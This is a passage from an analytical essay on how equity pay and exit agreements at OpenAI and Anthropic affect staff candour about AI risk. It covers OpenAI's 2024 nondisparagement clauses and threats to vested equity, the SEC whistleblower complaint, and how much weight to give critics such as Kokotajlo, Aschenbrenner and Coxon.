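### How well the model fits an AI company

Bénabou thinks collective denial is most likely in ventures that are built on new and complex technology and usually pay off, but carry a small chance of disaster. It is also more likely when people can't easily leave because they have put their money, skills or reputation into something they can't sell. Private AI companies seem to match this description closely, though some of his model's assumptions fit them better than others.

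The model assumes that colleagues make things worse by carrying on. If an AI system is dangerous, colleagues who keep building it put Joan at greater risk. But she may think that a rival would build it anyway and that her own company's decision to carry on therefore changes little. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. For an employee who accepts this, the relevant group is the whole industry, and denial at other companies could make the truth harder to face at her own.

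The optimism requirement fits some employees better than others. A person who joined an AI company because she thought catastrophe was quite likely doesn't meet it. But pay in shares tends to attract people who already expect the company to do well. Oyer and Schaefer calculate that a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the stock to rise 25 percent a year would prefer stock options to their cost in cash at 205 of the 216 firms they studied. Shares may therefore have attracted optimistic staff without changing anyone's mind, and someone who is optimistic about the share price can still be frightened of the technology.

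Bénabou also assumes that everyone sees the same news. That is roughly true of the public debate about AI risk, but a worrying test result may reach only a few people. Laboratory experiments can test his assumption that people protect their hopes by misreading evidence, but he shows that his main results don't depend on it. In another version of the model, people remember everything correctly but would rather not find out early, and they avoid information when their colleagues' ignorance exposes them to more risk. An evaluator who stops testing while the results still look good could be avoiding information for this reason.

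The model's assumption that employees have no exit is only partly realistic. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, their wealth depends less on their colleagues' decisions, and the model predicts less denial about the business. But neither selling nor quitting would protect them from a catastrophe, and people who never owned shares have the same reason to deny that risk. Denial of catastrophic risk among AI staff therefore would not, by itself, show that their equity caused it.

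In the model, leaders have more influence than anyone else. Workers tend to adopt their manager's realism or denial, because they can lose their jobs over the manager's delusions, while the manager usually loses much less from theirs. Two companies that pay their staff identically could therefore differ a great deal in how honestly those staff think about risk, depending on how realistic their leaders are. At Anthropic, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi.

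Bénabou suggests a way to tell denial from fear. People who keep quiet because they are afraid should still act on their real beliefs in private. If Joan praises the company's business in public but sells every share she can, she probably doesn't believe what she says. But the test works badly for beliefs about extinction, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to swap her shares for bonds that would become just as worthless.

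Denial can also lead to pressure on dissenters to keep quiet. When a dissenter reminds the rest of the group of bad news they have managed to forget, the others lose their peace of mind, and they may gain nothing if they have already committed themselves to the project. Bénabou calls their refusal to listen "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. His model implies that a group facing this danger would do better to protect dissenters in advance, because once the bad news arrives its members may all prefer to silence them.

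## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Vesting normally ends a company's power to take equity back, but OpenAI's exit agreements kept a former employee's vested equity at risk for the rest of her life.

Piper (2024) revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The news site Vox, where she worked, published key documents the following week.

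### What a departing employee had to sign

Suppose Joan, the invented employee with $4 million of vested equity, worked at OpenAI and resigned in early 2024. Her equity is in profit participation units. One of the contracts governing them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), required her to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. If she didn't, OpenAI would cancel all her units, including the vested ones, effective the day she left. She would also have to repay any profits she had received on them since leaving.

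In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Companies often ask for one in exchange for severance pay, so Joan would have had little reason to worry about this clause when she joined. The clause described a release of claims about events up to her departure, but the contract also let OpenAI decide the release's "form and substance", and the document OpenAI used went much further.

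In 2024 OpenAI (2024) sent departing staff a letter repeating the 60-day rule and a release that became void unless they signed it within seven days. By signing, Joan would agree to these terms:

1. She gives up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows.
2. She will not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise has no end date.
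3. She will not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers, or current and prospective employees.
4. She will keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, her tax adviser, her accountant and her immediate family. If her husband tells someone, she is liable.
5. If OpenAI establishes that she broke the agreement, it can recover damages, legal fees and her equity.

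In return, Joan would keep her vested units. OpenAI offered her nothing else.

The second term is a nondisparagement clause. It lists disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it could cover true statements. Piper describes it as a lifelong ban on criticizing OpenAI, which is roughly right, though Joan could argue that a careful account of a safety problem was not calculated to harm the company's reputation. She would have to do so in private arbitration, with $4 million at stake. Piper also writes that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Strictly, the secrecy clause covers the agreement's terms, so Joan could perhaps have said that she had signed something, but not that it stopped her from criticizing OpenAI.

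Joan could still give information to government agencies, and she kept her rights under labor law to act together with coworkers. These exceptions would help her if she had evidence of a crime, but much less if she thought OpenAI was taking a lawful but reckless risk, since the people she would most want to warn might be journalists or the public.

### Why the right to sell mattered

Joan could not sell her units without OpenAI's consent. In practice she had to wait for a tender offer, and the contract let OpenAI decide when to hold one, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part. Unless she sold them, her units entitled her only to a share of future profits, and OpenAI warned on the contract's first page that it "may never make a profit".

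According to Vox, at least one former employee declined to sign the first exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that replaced the threat to cancel his equity with a warning that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or other chances to sell.

The new threat, exclusion from tender offers, was harder to fight. OpenAI had to establish a breach before it could recover a signer's equity for criticizing the company, but it could exclude someone from a tender offer just by leaving them off the list. It could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

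Joan's choices would have looked like this:

| Joan's choice | Her $4 million of vested units | What she can say |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | She keeps them and can sell when OpenAI allows it | No disparaging statements, except to government agencies |
| Sign, then criticize OpenAI | OpenAI can try to recover them in arbitration, or keep her out of tender offers | She has spoken, but risks her equity and legal fees |
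| Refuse to sign | OpenAI can cancel them after 60 days, or keep her out of tender offers | Anything that isn't confidential |

OpenAI had also treated former employees less favorably in ordinary sales. CNBC (2024) reported in June 2024 that the company had held three rounds of tender offers and that former employees typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. OpenAI was also planning rounds in which staff could donate their equity, but it told employees that these would probably be for "active employees only", so employees who meant to give their units to charity also had a reason to stay.

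With hindsight, a ban on selling might have made Joan richer. If OpenAI had barred her from its later sales, she would still hold units in a company whose valuation had risen more than tenfold, although new shares would have diluted her stake. But she could not have known this in 2024, and until she could sell, she couldn't have used the money to buy a house or pay a lawyer.

The contract let OpenAI stop a former employee from selling her equity, but also force her to sell it to the company at any time at fair market value. A forced sale in 2024 would have paid Joan in cash, but she would have missed the later gains. There is no public evidence that OpenAI forced a sale to punish a critic.

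Another clause lets OpenAI cancel a person's vested equity, but only if it removes them from the partnership for certain listed reasons. This is narrower than Vox's report, which said the clause covered anyone OpenAI fired. Still, one of the listed reasons is that OpenAI has decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and a company could plausibly decide that about a persistent critic.

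### OpenAI's response

On 17 May, after Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

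Altman apologized the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that the exit documents should never have mentioned canceling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted.

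On 22 May Vox published its second report, which included papers with Altman's and Kwon's signatures. OpenAI said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. On 23 May it wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce their nondisparagement terms.

OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticize the former employee. The standard release did not include that promise, so people who had signed only that document were now free to criticize the company. The exception probably applies mostly to senior people who negotiated their departures, and some of them may know more than anyone about how OpenAI made its decisions. Kwon repeated the exception in a letter to US senators on 31 July, according to NDTV (2024).

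OpenAI's promises in May did not cover tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported on June 24 that the company had changed its tender offer rules that month. OpenAI told shareholders that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit", which suggests that the limits had differed before. It also let former staff who worked for competitors take part and gave up its power to force equity buybacks. Current employees would still have priority if people wanted to sell more equity than buyers would take.

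In May a spokesperson had told Vox that former employees could historically sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That may be true of the price, but it omits the other terms, and Fortune (2024) reports that earlier tender offers penalized people who had joined competitors. By December, the new rules meant that Dario Amodei and other Anthropic leaders who had worked at OpenAI might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

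OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to include former staff, since they took part in the October 2025 sale. But the promise is a policy, which a company can change more easily than a contract. The senators had asked OpenAI to rule out punishing critics by other means, such as keeping them out of tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, which did not address their request.

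### What Altman and Kwon knew

No report has identified anyone whose vested equity OpenAI canceled, which is consistent with the company's account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign the exit agreement, believed that he had given up his equity, but OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity, even for people who had not signed.

Altman's statement that he didn't know is harder to assess. His signature is on OpenAI's contract of April 2023, which contains the 60-day cancellation clause and gives the company power over tender offers. Vox asked OpenAI whether this contradicted his statement, and OpenAI did not answer that question. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know.

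Altman's signature shows that he approved the terms, but not that he had read them. The contract runs to more than fifty pages of dense legal text, and chief executives often sign such papers on their lawyers' advice. It also mentions only a release of claims, so he could have read all of it without learning that the release would ban criticism. But his apology was about the threat to cancel equity, which is in the contract he signed. The published documents don't establish whether he failed to take in what he was signing or made a false statement.

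The evidence about Kwon is stronger. The exit letter he signed as OpenAI's general counsel is short, and one sentence in it requires the employee to sign a release to keep her vested units. It is hard to see how he could have missed this. He may have meant that the team had only recently recognized it as a problem, and he did accept the blame.

Other people at OpenAI knew about the threat and used it. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Vox. After a former employee had sought legal advice, OpenAI switched to a threat about tender offers, which suggests that someone there saw a problem with the first threat and looked for a replacement. Vox could not establish who approved it.

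Whether Altman knew would have made little difference to Joan. She would still have faced a letter from OpenAI's general counsel, a seven-day deadline and the risk of losing $4 million.

### How an unenforceable threat can silence people

An arbitrator might well have refused to enforce the nondisparagement term in OpenAI's exit agreement, because a contract usually requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", though unusual terms can still be lawful.

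OpenAI could have replied that Joan's units always depended on her signing a release, and that she accepted this condition when she took them. But she had agreed only to give up legal claims about the past, and OpenAI's right to choose the wording of the release may not have allowed it to add a promise never to criticize the company. No public ruling addressed these arguments before OpenAI released people from the term.

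Even if Joan were 90 percent sure she would win, a 10 percent chance of losing $4 million would mean an expected loss of $400,000, and the loser would normally also have to pay the winner's legal fees. Most of the benefit of her speaking would go to other people. OpenAI risked little by making the threat, because another clause kept the rest of the release in force if an arbitrator struck out the nondisparagement clause.

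The secrecy term made the threat more effective. Joan could ask a lawyer about the agreement, but she couldn't ask former colleagues whether they had signed it or what their lawyers had told them. If one of them fought OpenAI in arbitration and won, she might never hear about it. In a discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of people who might still be under the agreement's terms, one former employee mentions relying on "more recent legal advice" about the whole agreement, which came after the person had signed.

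OpenAI never canceled anyone's equity, but that is also weak evidence that it didn't intend to carry out the threat, because it would have had no reason to cancel any if everyone had complied. Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure.

It is unclear how much criticism the agreements prevented. Piper presents them as the reason former employees said so little about that spring's departures. The secrecy terms seem to have worked, since the agreements drew little public attention until 2024. But some people who left may have had nothing critical to say, and others may have kept quiet to protect friendships or their careers. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, said publicly on the morning of 17 May that he was worried the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. It isn't clear whether he had signed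 an exit agreement.

The agreements restricted what former employees said, and there is no evidence that they changed what those people believed. But they could have affected other people's judgment. An engineer deciding whether to join OpenAI or stay there would want to hear from people who had left, and the agreements discouraged them from telling her anything damaging about the company.

### Former employees in public roles

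Some people who leave OpenAI go on to advise governments, test AI models or comment on the industry. The secrecy term prohibited those who had signed the exit agreement from telling their audiences that it restricted their criticism of the company. Audiences who knew about this conflict of interest could have taken it into account.

Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell who had signed, and it cast doubt on some people who were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally included Chris Painter of METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, but they were later removed because all three reported that they hadn't signed.

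The compilers also removed Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, in her case because she reported that she had recently been released from her agreement. Nothing suggests that the agreement changed METR's findings. But METR's credibility depends on its independence from the companies whose models it tests, and anyone relying on its work would have wanted to know about the restriction.

Another former employee in the same discussion left before the vesting cliff, and so had no vested equity for OpenAI to threaten and never came under a nondisparagement agreement.

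### The complaint to the SEC

A company may not stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the SEC, the US market regulator. In 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements prevented such reports. A letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, asked the agency to act quickly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

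The whistleblowers' law firm listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
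- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. It allows former employees to give information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the first allegation, at least for people who signed that version. But it also requires them to get written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing confidential information. OpenAI could argue that the agency exception overrides this requirement, but an employee reading the document without a lawyer might not be sure.

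The fourth allegation has more support. Under the release, an employee may take part in a government investigation but waives any money that results. One passage limits the waiver to money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its rewards from its own fund, so OpenAI could argue that she would still get her reward. Another passage has no such limit. An employee deciding whether to risk her career by reporting could easily conclude that she would get no reward.

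The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, inspect all of its contracts containing nondisclosure terms and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a US senator who has campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements, asked Altman how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the SEC had investigated OpenAI. According to Press Herald (2024), Altman said the same day that in May OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, and that it had never used that right.

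The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It can investigate a company and close the case without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that it found nothing wrong. It still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The rule forbids "any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, so a company could break it with a threat it never carries out.

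### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms, though in a milder form. In the summer of 2024, cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June.

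McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. If that is right, an employee who refused to sign lost her severance pay but kept the shares she had earned. Severance is a new benefit the company offers in exchange for the promise, and it is usually worth much less than the equity. She would therefore have been under much less pressure to sign than Joan.

Anthropic's agreements may have had a similar problem with secrecy. McCandlish wrote that people were free to say they had signed a nondisparagement agreement, but he admitted that some earlier agreements had not made this clear. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. OpenAI's release of its former staff was broader in that it covered criticism of any kind, though it excluded people with mutual agreements. A former Anthropic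 employee who wanted to criticize the company's business practices might still have wondered whether that counted as raising a safety concern.

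## Employees who gave up equity

Only a few people have publicly given up equity in an AI company and then criticized the company. The best-known are Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026. They gave up quite different things, though Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his vested equity, which TIME values at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote online that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both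 figures are right, the family expected to be left with about $350,000.

In April 2025 he described the decision to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He and his wife discussed it for some time, consulted friends and took legal advice. One powerful argument for signing was that OpenAI would never dare to sue him, so he could keep the money and criticize the company anyway. Refusing was easier because he had already earned two years of OpenAI pay, and because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, after which extra money might not matter much. He was still very afraid, especially of breaking the law by accident.

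His refusal left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing any confidential evidence behind his distrust of the company. He said little at first, and wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. In June 2024 he said publicly that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, and that it never did. He also signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI staff asked for protection when they raise concerns about risk.

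Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his equity. His 60 days to sign ran until 31 May at the earliest, and on 23 May OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. In the 2025 interview he contrasted himself with Aschenbrenner, who he believed "just actually lost it". It is unclear whether Kokotajlo has since sold his units. If he hasn't, they are probably worth several times what he expected to lose.

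### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him shortly before Kokotajlo resigned. He gave his account in a podcast interview on 4 June 2024.

By his account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was badly protected against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. The company gave him an official warning for sharing it. It later fired him for leaking information, citing a document he had sent to outside researchers. He says he had removed anything confidential from that document, and that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo.

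Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year and had not reached his vesting cliff, so he did not yet own any of his equity, which was worth close to $1 million. He says OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Kokotajlo gave Patel the same account as he understood it, but neither man knew for certain that Aschenbrenner never received the equity.

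Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave, so his sacrifice was refusing to sign. That left him free to speak publicly about his dismissal and OpenAI's security. He was also starting a business. *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a page on his website For Our Posterity, lists "starting an AGI investment firm" among the interview's topics.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he switched from training models to safety research a week before resigning. On 8 September he announced on X that he had quit. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that, according to Mint, drew more than 125 million views.

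Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, reports that an employee had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before any equity vests. The employee had therefore not yet earned any equity, although the headline says that he "gave up his equity". The value of his grant isn't public. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI.

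Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with his post unless he meant that racing toward superintelligence is irresponsible even when a company does it carefully. He seems to have meant something like this, since he said he worried about what the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to do later. His resignation is therefore evidence of how one insider judged the race, and he did not claim to expose misconduct at Anthropic.

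### Losing earned equity and leaving before it vests

| Person | How he left | Equity at stake | Vested? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI, April 2024 | About $2 million | Yes | He almost certainly kept it |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI fired him, 2024 | Close to $1 million, by his account | No, but OpenAI offered to vest it if he signed | He apparently lost it |
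| Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic, September 2026 | Not public | No | He lost it by leaving |

Kokotajlo was willing to lose vested equity, which was pay for work he had already done. Almost everyone who resigns gives up some unvested equity, whatever their reasons, and a new employer may replace it. Leaving before equity vests is therefore usually weaker evidence of conviction than refusing to sign away the right to criticize.

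Coxon's resignation is somewhat stronger evidence than most because he left two months before he would have earned six months' worth of his grant at once. If the grant was worth $4.8 million over four years, or $100,000 a month, staying would have earned him $600,000. But Free Press Journal reports that he said the money barely affected his decision.

A vesting cliff makes it expensive to object early, because employees who leave before it get no equity. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was removing the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company said it wanted new employees to take more risks. The change means that someone OpenAI fired after ten months, as Aschenbrenner might have been, would probably already own some equity, which the company could not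 offer in exchange for silence.

### People who spoke after OpenAI released them

William Saunders, another member of the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. When someone asked him why, he replied "no comment". On 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from their nondisparagement terms, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name.

This would be consistent with an exit agreement having kept him quiet, but it isn't clear whether he had signed one, and he may have found it easier to speak as part of a group. Beth Barnes of METR had been under an agreement, but there is no sign that she was withholding a particular criticism. So although OpenAI's terms covered many people, it is hard to point to one who signed, withheld a specific warning and then gave it after the release.

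### Why sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than of truth

The writer Scott Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario about the next few years of AI. He told Patel that people in AI are hard to trust because they have so much money invested in the hype. He called Kokotajlo's attempt to sacrifice millions of dollars an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". The attempt is good evidence of honesty but much weaker evidence of competence.

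Suppose Joan leaves her AI company and says in public that it is reckless. A listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is sincere and a 50 percent chance that she has a grudge or wants attention. Then he learns that she gave up $4 million to be free to speak. If 20 percent of sincere critics would do that but only 2 percent of insincere ones would, her sacrifice is ten times as likely if she is sincere. The probability that she is sincere therefore rises from 50 percent to 91 percent.

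Now suppose the listener initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that the company was reckless, and that employees are twice as likely to believe this at a reckless company as at a careful one. If he were certain that Joan was sincere, he would double the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which is 46 percent. If she is insincere, her accusation tells him nothing about the company and he should stay at 30 percent. His actual estimate falls between the two:

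| What the listener knows | Chance that Joan is sincere | Chance that the company is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from Joan yet | – | 30% |
| She accuses the company | 50% | 38% |
| She gave up $4 million to do so | 91% | 45% |

Her sacrifice makes it almost certain that she is sincere, but it raises the chance that she is right by only seven percentage points. Even if she gave up $40 million, that chance could not rise above 46 percent, because sincere employees are often wrong.

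This assumes that Joan would give up as much for a mistaken belief as for a correct one. Someone who had seen damning test results might be more willing to give up her equity than someone who was vaguely uneasy. If sincere critics were twice as likely to make the sacrifice at a reckless company as at a careful one, the final figure would be 60 percent. So a sacrifice can be evidence about the company too, but only if people with good evidence are more willing to make it.

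Giving up equity may not be good evidence that an employee's belief is correct when the belief itself makes money seem less important. Kokotajlo cared less about the equity partly because he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. His choice suggests he was sincere, but someone who was wrong about superintelligence would have had the same reason to give up the money. An employee who thought the risk was real but modest would be more likely to keep their equity, so the people who give it up will tend to be the most alarmed, whether or not they are right.

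Alexander had better evidence of Kokotajlo's competence in a forecast of AI progress that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Alexander thought it almost exactly right, while Kokotajlo said he got "a bunch of stuff right, a bunch of stuff wrong". Readers can check the forecast against what happened, but they can't check whatever he saw inside OpenAI because he has to keep it confidential.

The calculation should use what the person expected to lose when he decided. OpenAI's later change of policy doesn't make Kokotajlo's refusal less impressive if he expected to lose the money. Patel, who had discussed it with him, thought he did.

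### What critics stand to gain

A critic who gives up equity may get something else in return. If Joan expected her resignation to make her famous, more insincere people might do the same. If 10 percent of them would, rather than 2 percent, the chance that she is sincere would fall from 91 percent to 67 percent.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a nondisparagement agreement helped his later career. He now directs the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and Alexander cited the refusal as one reason for joining the work. In online discussions of the decision in 2024, one person argued that anyone who signed a nondisparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety. Others discussed paying people who refused. A researcher who planned to work in AI safety, where donors and colleagues care about independence, therefore had a professional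 reason not to sign.

But Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have expected much of this. He told Patel that he had imagined a small news story and some praise from people who work on AI safety, and was surprised by the uproar. He also waited before making detailed criticisms, which someone seeking attention would be unlikely to do. His professional interests are a better reason for caution about what he says now, since his organization is known for predicting rapid AI progress and would lose some standing if he decided that progress was slow.

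Aschenbrenner's interests are larger and easier to identify. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund by October 2025. His refusal to sign is still good evidence that he valued his freedom to criticize OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about his later predictions that AI will soon be enormously powerful, because those predictions help attract investors to his fund.

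Holding shares in a rival company can also motivate criticism. Coxon criticized Anthropic while holding equity in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic lost customers or staff. But his post attacked both companies, and he called for coordination between them and perhaps a temporary pause, which would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity. A wish to help OpenAI therefore doesn't explain his criticism well. That motive would be a more serious concern if a critic attacked only the company in which he held no shares.

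### The employees nobody hears from

The public hears mostly from employees who leave and speak out, and much less from those who share their fears but stay quiet or who looked at the same evidence and were satisfied.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 employees at one company think the company is reckless, and 4 percent of those 50 say so publicly. At another company 500 employees think so, but only 0.4 percent of them say so publicly. Each company has two public critics, although ten times as many people at the second agree with them. Equity could explain the lower rate of speaking out at the second company, if employees there have more to lose, but so could stricter confidentiality or a tighter job market.

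A few alarmed resignations may also be weak evidence about a large company. If one in a thousand AI employees would resign in alarm even from a well-run company, about five of Anthropic's 5,300 would do so. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* repeats the Wall Street Journal's observation that Coxon was one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over AI risk. The low number of such departures could mean that staff trust the company, that their equity keeps them there or that they think they can do more good from inside.

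The 2024 departures from OpenAI are more informative because they came from a small group. One list had seven safety researchers who left in the six months to May, when the superalignment team had about 20 people, though not all seven belonged to it. That many departures are unlikely to be due to chance. But they can't all count as protests, because OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner.

Signing an exit agreement doesn't prove someone put money first, either. Kokotajlo told Patel that several of his friends signed on their last day without reading all the paperwork. The threat to their equity was at the top, while the promise not to criticize OpenAI came a couple of pages later. He thought others had probably decided OpenAI would never enforce it.

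Employees who stay at an AI company may still be worried about the technology. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with his concerns and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent, according to Free Press Journal. Their statements show that at least some staff can voice extreme worries about the technology while they still have jobs to lose, although it may be harder to accuse their own employer of a specific failure.

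### Warnings and reassurances from people who hold shares

Equity can affect how much weight a critic's warning deserves even if he keeps it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of equity that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had ended. The next morning he advised his former colleagues to sell shares whenever they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. Roytburg (2026) reports in *I'm just stuck* that Ho thought OpenAI's valuation was unlikely to double after the listing but could plausibly halve. If it halved, he would lose $350,000, and he said the equity was a huge proportion of his net worth.

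Saying this probably lost Ho very little money, since one researcher's opinion hardly changes OpenAI's value. His warning deserves extra weight because he had a financial reason to believe the opposite. The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and two evaluators test it. The one without shares warns of danger 80 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. The one with shares needs stronger evidence to warn anyone, so she does so 50 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it is safe.

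| What the evaluator reports | Chance of danger if she has no shares | Chance of danger if she has shares |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 50% | 71% |
| The model is safe | 6% | 12% |

The shareholder's warning is more convincing because she rarely gives a false one. Her reassurance is less convincing but correct 88 percent of the time, so a listener who assumed she was wrong because she owned shares would usually be mistaken. She is still the worse evaluator, because she misses half of the dangerous models while her colleague misses a fifth.

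A warning from a shareholder doesn't always deserve this extra weight. If owning shares halved how often she warned in both cases, to 40 percent and 10 percent, her warning would be exactly as informative as her colleague's. It deserves more weight only if her financial interest keeps her quiet when the evidence is weak but not when it is strong.

The warning also has to go against the speaker's interest. Ho's claim that OpenAI is overvalued clearly does. But he also told Roytburg that AI models lack the judgment to do good research and that future progress will depend on tasks whose results are hard to check. His new company plans to sell AI developers data for such tasks, so this part of his argument helps his business.

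Warnings about extinction are harder to classify. A claim that AI could soon kill everyone also implies that it will be extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Coxon felt the need to say that his post was "not a marketing stunt". A call for regulation or a pause more clearly conflicts with a shareholder's interest. By this reasoning, if Kokotajlo still holds OpenAI equity, his calls for caution deserve extra weight, but his predictions of imminent superintelligence do not.

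Reassurance from someone who is leaving can be just as hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, three days before the exit agreements became public. His status at the company had been unclear since he tried to remove Altman the previous November, according to Business Insider's Getahun. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He may have meant it, but departing staff could still lose their vested equity if they criticized the company, so he might have written much the same message even if he didn't.

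## What AI employees have said and done as a group while holding shares

Letters signed by many employees at once show more about the thousands who stay than a few resignations do, because outsiders can count the signatures and see who withheld their names.

### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned the following week.

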